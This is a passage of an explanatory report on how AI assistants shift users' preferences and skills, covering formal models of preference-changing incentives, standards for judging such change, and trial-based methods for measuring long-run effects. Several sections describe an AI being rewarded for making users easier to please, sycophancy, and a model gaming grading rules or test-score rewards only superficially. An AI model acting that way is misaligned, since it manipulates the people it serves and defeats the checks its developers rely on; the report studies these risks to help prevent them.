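| What the assistant gives | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences held at the time | Score by final preferences |
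|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, hints | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hints, answers | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| Answers, hints | 16 | 8 | 18 |
| Answers, answers | 12 | 22 | 32 |

Two steps of answers score 6 + 16 = 22 by the preferences she holds at each step, and two steps of hints score 20. By her initial preferences, the answers score 12 and the hints still score 20. Compared with hints, answers score 4 points less at the first step and 6 more at the second, so training the assistant on her current approval over both steps rewards it for changing her preferences. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the assistant having a concept of manipulation.

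The incentive grows with time. Over n steps, the lead of answers over hints is

6 + 16·(n − 1) − 10·n = 6·n − 10

This is −4 for one step, 2 for two steps and 50 for ten. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough planning period.

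Making the AI plan only one step ahead would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait, which gets a click now but makes readers distrust the site later. An AI that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

### The cost of each standard

Judging each moment by the **preferences held at the time** respects the person living through it, but it rewards the AI for making people easier to please. It also requires adding up scores the same person gave before and after she changed. The student's 16 after the change outweighs her earlier 10 only if she uses the scale the same way both times. If she has merely become more generous with her scores, and the later ones should be halved, answers total 6 + 8 = 14, which is less than the total for hints.

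**Initial preferences.** Judging outcomes by the student's initial preferences removes the reward for making her easier to please, but it can also keep people stuck with the preferences they started with. A therapy chatbot that follows a client's initial preferences would keep encouraging his unhealthy habits of thought, even if he would have come to question them. This standard also doesn't stop the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it, but the assistant keeps pushing because it is still judged by his initial preferences.

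**Final preferences.** People often judge an experience more accurately afterwards, when they know how it turned out. But judging by final preferences gives an AI the most freedom to change people, because the preferences it overrode no longer count. In the tutoring example, a single step of giving answers changes the student enough that she rates that step at 16, against 10 for a step of hints. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models resembles this standard, because raters judge responses after reading them.

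A compromise is to give some weight to each set of preferences. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice weighs the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. In the tutoring example, if initial preferences get a weight of w and final ones the rest, two steps of answers score

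12·w + 32·(1 − w) = 32 − 20·w

Two steps of hints score 20 for any w, so hints win only if w is above 0.6. Someone still has to choose w.

The same numbers can also describe a change for the better, so better mathematics won't settle which changes are acceptable. Suppose a child values an hour of videos at 10 and an hour at the piano at 6, and after some practice values the piano at 16 and videos at 2. Most parents would be pleased. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist and an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman into exercising. They give both cases identical numbers, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike.

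Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule. The AI may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Which plans pass depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If the student would otherwise get equally good hints from a textbook, any plan with answers fails, because it scores below 20 by her initial preferences. If she would otherwise get no help, worth 0 by both sets of preferences, all four plans pass. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule as so conservative that in practice it would often recommend inaction.

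### Endorsement on reflection

A more demanding standard is whether people approve of a change after thinking about it carefully. *Constructive Alignment* turns this into a limit on regret:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's state at the end, D is how strongly they would then prefer that some of it had gone differently, and ε is the most regret the designers will tolerate. This test has the same weakness as relying on final preferences. The student who got answers would rather have answers than hints, so she regrets nothing and the assistant passes.

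The paper therefore adds other limits. For example, the AI must not move people's preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as a human tutor in education, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. A limit on the size of a change can still block good changes. The paper acknowledges that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction.

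*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts preferences that an AI has induced with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. Openness to revision is the easiest of these to test. Researchers could switch the student back to hints for a month, show her how she and others did on unaided tests, and ask which she wants. If she still chooses answers, that is much better evidence that she endorses the choice than the rating she gave at the time.

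Reflection can also create the preference it is meant to reveal. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to consider trade-offs. But a stable preference may still result from influence, especially if the same AI leads the discussion. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences and may want to ignore others, and that they need to know what caused a change to tell which kind it is. Developers face the same problem when raters' criteria drift as they grade.

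### Preferences that adapt to what is available

The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe adaptive preferences. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. People may likewise stop wanting what they can't have without realizing why, and their contentment is then poor evidence that they have lost nothing. A student who can no longer write an essay alone may sincerely say that she never cared about writing.

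This worry applies only if the person's options have shrunk and her preference has changed to fit. Someone who tries both hints and answers and keeps both available may have changed her mind for good reasons. Adapting to a lost option can also be sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who learns to love swimming isn't deceiving himself, and the philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended many adaptive preferences as rational. A practical test is to restore the lost option, with enough help to make it a real one, and see whether the person takes it up. If the student still doesn't want to write after a few weeks of good teaching, it is harder to call her preference sour grapes.

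### Tools as part of the mind

Some abilities that people seem to lose by using AI may not be lost. In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he wrote in it. On this view, a test that takes away someone's AI measures only part of that person's abilities.

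An AI assistant is less dependable than a notebook in some ways. Its developer can replace the model overnight, and it can be wrong about things its user never knew. In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but he wrote the entries himself. Someone who trusts an AI in the same way can't oversee it, so users are less able to check a tool the better it meets Clark and Chalmers's condition of trust.

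In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that AI can become part of a person's thinking. They point out that people have always reorganised their mental work around tools such as writing, often without any decline. But they see a danger in "unstructured delegation", in which the AI also takes over evaluation and nobody has decided what the person should still do. They want AI to give its reasons, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources, while people keep responsibility for goals and values. This is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether those measures work.

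### Recovering a skill when needed

A lost skill matters less if the person can relearn it before needing it. That depends on how long relearning takes and how much warning the person will have. A translator who needs a week's practice has enough time if she knows her software contract ends next month, but a pilot has no time to practise once the autopilot has failed.

This standard is easier to measure than endorsement. An employer can compare how long people need to regain their old level of skill with how much notice they would get of a real failure. People who never learned the skill (foregone learning) will need far longer because they have to start from the beginning. The standard also covers only skills people can regain by practising. It doesn't cover lost friendships, for example, which someone may not win back even after relearning how to make conversation.

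### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. An assistant that gives hints to an adult who asked for an answer is paternalistic, even if the hints would teach her more. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others feared bias but disagreed about its direction.

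The objection is strong when a change affects only the person who chose it, and much weaker when the change harms others. Developers still can't be neutral, because they have to choose some default, and any default will influence people. But the objection is a reason to prefer defaults that users can change. Several survey respondents made exceptions of this kind, for example that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

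People can also restrict themselves, as Alice did. If the assistant holds her to her first instruction, her earlier decision overrides what she wants now, but if it drops the instruction as soon as she asks, the instruction is pointless. She could instead have asked the assistant to wait a day before accepting any change to the instruction. That would keep a passing craving from undoing it and still let her change her mind.

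### Three cases

| Standard | A navigator no longer reads maps | A doctor detects less without AI | A user prefers a chatbot to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Likely, if he knows when the device can fail | Not enough, because patients bear the cost | Common, but the chatbot may have shaped it |
| Adaptive preferences | Little worry while he could relearn | Little relevance, because the problem is performance | Serious worry if the friends have gone |
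| Tool as part of one's abilities | Passes where the device works | Passes only if the AI is always on | Covers advice, but not being a friend in return |
| Recovery when needed | Usually possible before a trip | Impossible during a procedure | Doubtful, because friends may not wait |
| Paternalism | Strong reason to leave him alone | Weak reason | Strong reason, though the default still needs choosing |

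Losing navigation skills is acceptable by all five standards for a motorist who follows satellite navigation around a city. The result is different for a ship's officer, who would have no time to relearn chart-reading if the satellite signal failed near rocks, and whose passengers never agreed to that risk. An employer can reasonably require the officer to practise, so whether the loss is acceptable depends on the job as well as the skill.

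In the Polish colonoscopy study, the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Suppose AI caused the whole fall, which the study can't establish, and that doctors find adenomas in 34.4 percent of procedures when the system is on, an invented figure. If q is the share of procedures done with AI, patients as a group do at least as well as before when

34.4·q + 22.4·(1 − q) ≥ 28.4

This holds if q is at least 0.5. A hospital that used the system for a third of its procedures would find fewer adenomas than before it bought the system. It could fix this by restoring the doctors' skill or by using the system in every procedure. Constant use satisfies the extended-mind standard, but it puts patients at risk when the system fails and leaves doctors less able to notice the failure. Even above the break-even point, patients examined without AI would do worse than before and could fairly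 complain.

The chatbot user is the hardest case to judge. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) felt that their relationships with AI companions met their mental-health needs. Some used a companion to keep up with treatment or to get through the time between therapy sessions. Others described spending more and more time with it at the expense of friends. Some also described the relationship as largely one-sided, which let them focus almost entirely on their own needs. This may be a relief to someone who spends the day caring for others, but it gives them little practice in attending to a friend's needs.

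The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that a sycophantic chatbot can make friends seem less understanding by comparison. People using a neutral AI felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With a sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them. If people prefer the chatbot because it always agrees with them, their preference is weak evidence that it is better for them.

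Whether a change is acceptable also depends on the person's social life beforehand. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions can improve the well-being of people who already have a moderate social network, and they warn that long use may make users less willing to tolerate disagreement or delayed reassurance. Someone with no friends nearby may be better off with a chatbot than with nobody, but the worry about adaptive preferences is also strongest for them. A fair test would be to give such users a break from the chatbot and real chances to meet people, then ask them again what they prefer. In a two-week experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness, which suggests that some users would change their minds. Until someone runs that test, there is a good case for informing adults about the risk and making chatbots less flattering by default, but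 not for restricting adults' use.

### When social norms change

These judgments depend on today's norms, such as the belief that friendship should be mutual. Norms change, and AI that learns people's values may affect how fast. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that AI should therefore reason about values over the long term. They add that people often compromise on a value for a while without giving it up, so an AI shouldn't treat every exception as a change in values.

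Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. In its simplest form,

change in V = α·(M − V) + w·(E − V)

change in M = λ·(V − M)

V is a user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the values that best fit current conditions. The assistant learns M from the user's past at rate λ and pulls V towards M with strength α. Experience pulls V towards E with strength w.

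If conditions change steadily, users end up behind them by

lag = (α + λ) / (λ·w) × speed of change

With the paper's default values (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), users are 40 steps behind. If the assistant did not influence them, they would be 20 steps behind. If it influenced them but updated its picture of them five times as fast, the lag would be 24 steps.

Users would have little reason to notice. In the model, they use the assistant less when its picture of them is wrong, but the picture is only 10 steps behind the user, which would reduce use by just 0.2 percent at the default speed of change. The researchers call this a "trust trap" because user and assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. Sycophancy makes it worse by hiding any disagreement.

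Institutions can slow down as well, because in an extension of the model they follow public opinion. People who keep their old values therefore also slow changes in the conditions they are supposed to adapt to. If institutions follow opinion at the same rate as people learn from experience, norms change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. With the default assistant, they change at a third of that speed.

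The researchers suggest that an assistant should pull less and learn faster when its user has fallen behind. This helps after a sudden shock in their simulations, but a real assistant could not observe E directly. The results also depend on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their own past. An assistant that pushed everyone towards its developer's values would cause different problems. In another extension, such a push makes distinct communities more alike.

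The model also assumes that E is the right direction to move in. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. They also acknowledge that a strong pull towards people's earlier values might protect people when a change is harmful. An assistant that always adapts would help its users adjust to losing those protections as readily as to a new technology.

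## Training and testing AI systems for long-run effects on users

A developer who has decided which changes in users are acceptable still has to build a system that avoids causing the others. Training on immediate ratings does little to help. Denton and colleagues at Google call this problem alignment myopia, and in late 2026 they described what such ratings miss and what might replace them.

### What immediate ratings reward

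A user can tell within one conversation that an AI has saved them effort, finished a task or comforted them, and can rate it highly for that, but they can't yet know whether they will write less well next year or start avoiding difficult talks with friends. Training on these ratings therefore favours replies that feel helpful now, whatever their later effects.

Denton and colleagues want developers to find out when users' immediate and later interests agree and when they conflict. They acknowledge that training is only one of many influences on users. Their paper reviews other people's evidence, some of it weak. For example, they cite the year-long study of cancer specialists as showing that expertise eroded, although that study barely tested how well the specialists worked without AI.

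Ratings can miss benefits as well as harms. In the 19-university trial by Li and colleagues, instructor-designed AI tools raised exam scores but did not detectably change course evaluations (−0.11 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.10) or measures of engagement such as attendance and homework completion.

When the researchers asked students about the tools directly, those who said the tools had improved their experience of the course outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1, though only 41 percent of the students invited to the survey answered. The university could not have used these answers to measure how much anyone had learned.

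### The lesson from recommender systems

Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem if developers measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online. Companies first designed these systems to increase clicks, views and likes. They later recognised that these often don't match what users want in the long run, and began optimising for "long-term value" instead. But they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, which can leave problems such as addiction untouched or make them worse.

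An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. Retention figures don't distinguish a writer who returns every day because the assistant is useful from one who returns because she can no longer start a paragraph alone. Retention can also fall when the assistant succeeds, since a student who has understood algebra may stop asking about it.

Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being or suggesting breaks, but Denton and colleagues consider the measurement problem unsolved. They explain why better evidence rarely reaches the people who train models. Studies that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, and their results are hard to trace to a particular behaviour of the model because so much else happens in users' lives. The results also tend to arrive after developers have made their decisions.

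### Hints and learning modes

The mildest intervention is to change how a product behaves by default without retraining the model. For ChatGPT's study mode, for example, OpenAI worked with teachers and other specialists to write instructions that tell the model to guide students through a problem and check their understanding. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning.

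Fan found no published evaluation of learning outcomes for any such mode through mid-2026, but there are now at least two. Early results from OpenAI's trial of study mode showed a gain in microeconomics but no clear gain in neuroscience. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone.

The Sierra Leone trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose which classes would use Gemini's Guided Learning in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. The other classes had ordinary lessons without AI. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

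Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 standard deviations (SD) higher at the end (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Stronger students gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below.

This is good evidence that the whole package of lessons helped, at least until the end of term. It's weaker evidence for the learning mode itself, because no class used ordinary Gemini. The new devices, the work in pairs or the teachers' extra planning could account for part of the gain. The Turkish school trial did compare two versions of one chatbot. In that trial, giving hints prevented most of the harm but added no detectable learning.

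Students can get around a learning mode by switching it off. In Sierra Leone, the researchers set up the accounts so that Guided Learning was always on, and a teacher was in the room. Only 5 percent of the conversations, by volume, focused on getting direct answers. Students working at home can easily switch back to ordinary answers, according to Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*. A trial that let students switch would better estimate the mode's effect on homework.

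The right default may also depend on the user. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A company that based its default on the average result could therefore pick the wrong one for trainees.

Google is running trials of Guided Learning in several countries. In August, researchers registered *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2026), a trial of science teaching in India. Google Cloud reports a UK trial of LearnLM, a teaching model that Google has since built into Gemini. Students tutored by LearnLM under teachers' supervision were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than students with human tutors alone.

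### Written rules for behaviour

Developers can also write rules for how a model should treat its users, then train it on examples that follow the rules or have another AI score its replies against them. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When people come for emotional support, the constitution says the model should give it while showing that it cares about their other sources of support.

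The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Such misuse is a different risk from everyday reliance on a helpful product.

OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated grading rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. This is a large change in the model's replies, but such a test can't measure whether users became less reliant.

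A model can satisfy a rule like this superficially. If graders look for replies that encourage users to see other people, training may produce a model that ends every reply by suggesting a call to a friend but is otherwise just as hard to stop using. The model may also lack the information it needs to apply a rule. A single request for code doesn't show whether the user is an experienced engineer in a hurry or a student who will face an exam without AI.

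Models also do not always follow written instructions. In the university trial, about a third of the instructors described technical problems or repeated adjustments. One rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

### Rewards for whole conversations

Instead of scoring each reply alone, developers can score the conversation it leads to. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that does this by simulating what might happen next. For each possible reply, an AI plays the user and continues the conversation several times. In simplified form,

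reward for a reply = average score of the simulated conversations that begin with it

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, and the model could either write a generic one or ask about the job first. A rater might give the letter 7 out of 10 and the question 4. But if three simulated conversations that begin with the letter end with scores of 5, 6 and 4, the letter's reward is the average, 5. If three that begin with the question end with 8, 7 and 9, the question's reward is 8, and training favours asking it.

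The researchers tested the method with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant. Participants' comments suggested that assistants trained in the usual way tended to agree passively, while the one trained on whole conversations asked useful questions and made suggestions.

The researchers call this estimating the "long-term impact" of a reply, but the estimate extends only to the end of the conversation. An assistant that asks good questions and then writes the user's whole letter would score well even if the user never learned to write one. The model may also learn behavior that works with the simulated user but not with real ones. If the simulated user always answers patiently, for example, training may reward more questions than a busy person would tolerate.

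### Rewards judged in hindsight

A rater who judges advice before anyone has acted on it has to guess how it will turn out. *RLHS*, a 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues, proposes asking for the rating afterwards. Suppose a shopping assistant says that a television has a feature the customer wants. The customer would rate the answer highly at first, but may change their mind at home when they find the feature missing. Waiting for real consequences would slow down training, so the method simulates them and asks for a rating once the rater knows them.

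In an online study, people who used an assistant trained this way, with only simulated consequences, were more successful in achieving their goals and more satisfied than people who used one trained with ordinary RLHF.

Shopping suits the method because the consequences come quickly and are easy to predict. To apply it to effects on users' skills, developers would have to simulate how a year of receiving full answers changes a programmer, and nobody knows that yet. If the simulation assumed that users learn from every explanation they read, training would reward long explanations whether or not anyone learned from them.

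Hindsight ratings also have the weakness of any standard based on users' final preferences, because an AI can earn good ratings by changing what users want.

### Rewards from later tests

The most ambitious option is to train on what happens to real people months later. A company could recruit consenting users, randomly vary how much help the AI gives each one, and test them without AI after three months. It could then train a second model to predict the test scores from the conversations, and use that model's predictions as a reward when training the assistant.

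There is very little evidence about the effect of any single reply. A student who has 200 conversations in three months produces only one test score, which doesn't show which conversation helped. If successful students tend to ask for explanations, the predictor might learn to reward explanations, although those students may simply have been more motivated. Randomly varying the help protects against this error only for the features that the company varies.

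In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI could not link conversations to test scores because students shared devices. They want later trials to connect particular teaching moves with what students learn. That would be a first step towards a reward of this kind.

OpenAI has described a set of tools for measuring how ChatGPT affects students' learning. Some find moments in a conversation when a student might be learning and grade how well the model handled them. Others track the same student's persistence and study habits over time. The set also includes standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and can take in exam results. OpenAI says it wants to use the outcomes to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that the company had published no long-term results when it announced the tools in March 2026.

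Most of these tools grade conversations, so a developer who trained on all of them equally would mostly reward conversations that look educational. The exam results and supervised tests should get more weight because they come closest to measuring what users can do without help.

Even a reward based on real test scores could encourage bad teaching. An AI tutor could raise scores by drilling only the kinds of question on the test. It could also raise the average by discouraging weak students until they left the panel. Developers can limit these problems by changing the questions, counting everyone who joined, including those who left, and keeping a separate panel whose results they never use for training.

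### Training a simulated partner alongside the AI

All these methods train only the AI. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, instead trained an AI and a simulated human to adapt to each other. The pair had up to 80 steps to get the AI to a goal on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI could see only the squares around it, while the simulated human saw the whole map. They communicated through a small set of signals, such as compass directions and numbers.

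Training rewarded both partners for reaching the goal, and penalised either one for moving too far from its original behaviour:

penalty = λ × (change in behaviour − allowance), or 0 if the change is within the allowance

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adaptive pair succeeded in 85.5 percent of attempts, compared with 70.3 percent when only the AI adapted.

That comparison overstates how much mutual adaptation contributed, because the weaker system also lacked a component that gave the simulated human guidance and another that matched the partners' internal representations. The results may also be fragile. When Li and Song varied parts of their system to see which mattered, the best variant succeeded in only 15.6 percent of attempts.

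The allowance for human change is interesting because it turns a limit on influence into something a computer can enforce. But it works here only because the "human" is a neural network, so the researchers can calculate exactly how far its behaviour has moved and correct it directly. With real people, a developer would need repeated tests to estimate the change, and could adjust only the AI. Li and Song acknowledge that they used no human participants and did not study long-term adaptation, so their result is not evidence about what months of use would do to a person.

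### Fast tests of models and slow tests of people

A test of model behaviour can run thousands of conversations overnight and measure how often a model gives a full answer to someone who has asked to learn, or agrees with a false claim. Measuring human outcomes takes longer because people need time to change, and the model may change in the meantime. During the Sierra Leone trial, for example, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks.

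Tests that last a single session fall between the two. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors by how much people learned from them. Its 2,383 participants took a practice version of one section of the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test unaided. The tutors never saw the second test, so they could not teach its questions.

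People with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or one to two more correct answers out of 27. AI and human tutors produced equivalent average gains across the two sections combined, though the researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

The study took two months, which is fast enough to inform a release, but it was better at showing that tutoring works than at ranking tutors. Each AI tutor had about 150 sessions on average. Given the spread of scores, a simple comparison of two such tutors would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way, more than half the benefit of having a tutor at all. A company checking whether a new model teaches slightly worse than the old one would need many more people.

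*StudentBench* also shows how a behaviour test can mislead. One of its measures credits a tutor with each of six good teaching practices that appears at least once in a conversation. Northcutt and colleagues note that this favours tutors that talk more. A model trained on this measure could get full marks by using each practice once in an otherwise ordinary lecture.

A short study on people can also measure the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that access to ChatGPT improved students' work in an experiment with more than 1,000 participants. This result covers only how students performed with ChatGPT's help.

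### A sample release procedure

This procedure is for a company that wants its study assistant to give full answers by default instead of hints. It compares the two defaults rather than two models, so the comparison can continue when the company updates the model for everyone.

| Stage | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, within days | Run both defaults through simulated conversations that span many sessions. Count full answers to people who want to learn, agreement with errors, and discouragement of other sources of help | Fix any behaviour that breaks the written rules |
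| Before release, within two months | Give people an hour with one default, chosen at random, then an unaided test. Retest them a week later | Delay the release if the new default clearly lowers scores |
| At release | Randomly assign 3,490 consenting users to each default, with the option to switch | Publish the main outcome and the trigger before anyone starts |
| 3, 6 and 12 months later | Supervised tests without AI, including new kinds of problem and faulty AI answers to correct. Ask about difficulty cutting down | Apply the trigger |

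The main outcome is the total score on the unaided test. For a companion app, it would be how hard users find it to do without the AI, since an exam would not measure the main risk. An outside organisation should run the tests and keep the questions secret from the developers.

Testing three times at the usual 5 percent level could raise the overall risk of a false alarm to 14 percent. Dividing the 5 percent equally among the tests keeps the overall risk at or below 5 percent, but requires wider confidence intervals (98.3 percent instead of 95). The company then needs about 2,090 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD at a given test. Allowing for 40 percent to drop out raises this to the 3,490 in the table.

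The trigger depends on the average score with full answers minus the average score with hints:

| Confidence interval for the difference | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0 | Restore hints as the default within 30 days, and keep full answers as an option |
| Includes 0, with its lower end above −0.1 SD | Keep full answers and continue testing |
| Includes 0, with its lower end at or below −0.1 SD | Don't extend full answers to more users. If this is still the result at 12 months, recruit a larger panel |
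| Entirely above 0 | Keep full answers and offer them to the hints group after the last test |

The company would compare users by the group they were assigned to, even if they later switched. If more users can't cut down, or users catch a smaller share of AI errors, the company should investigate even if total scores don't fall. The trigger restores a default but doesn't ban full answers, so adults can still choose them.

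The company would rerun the behaviour tests on each model update. It would also need to run a new one-hour test if the assistant's rate of giving full answers changed markedly. After a year, the company could check whether the behaviour scores had predicted the panel's results. If they hadn't, it would need different behaviour tests before the next release.
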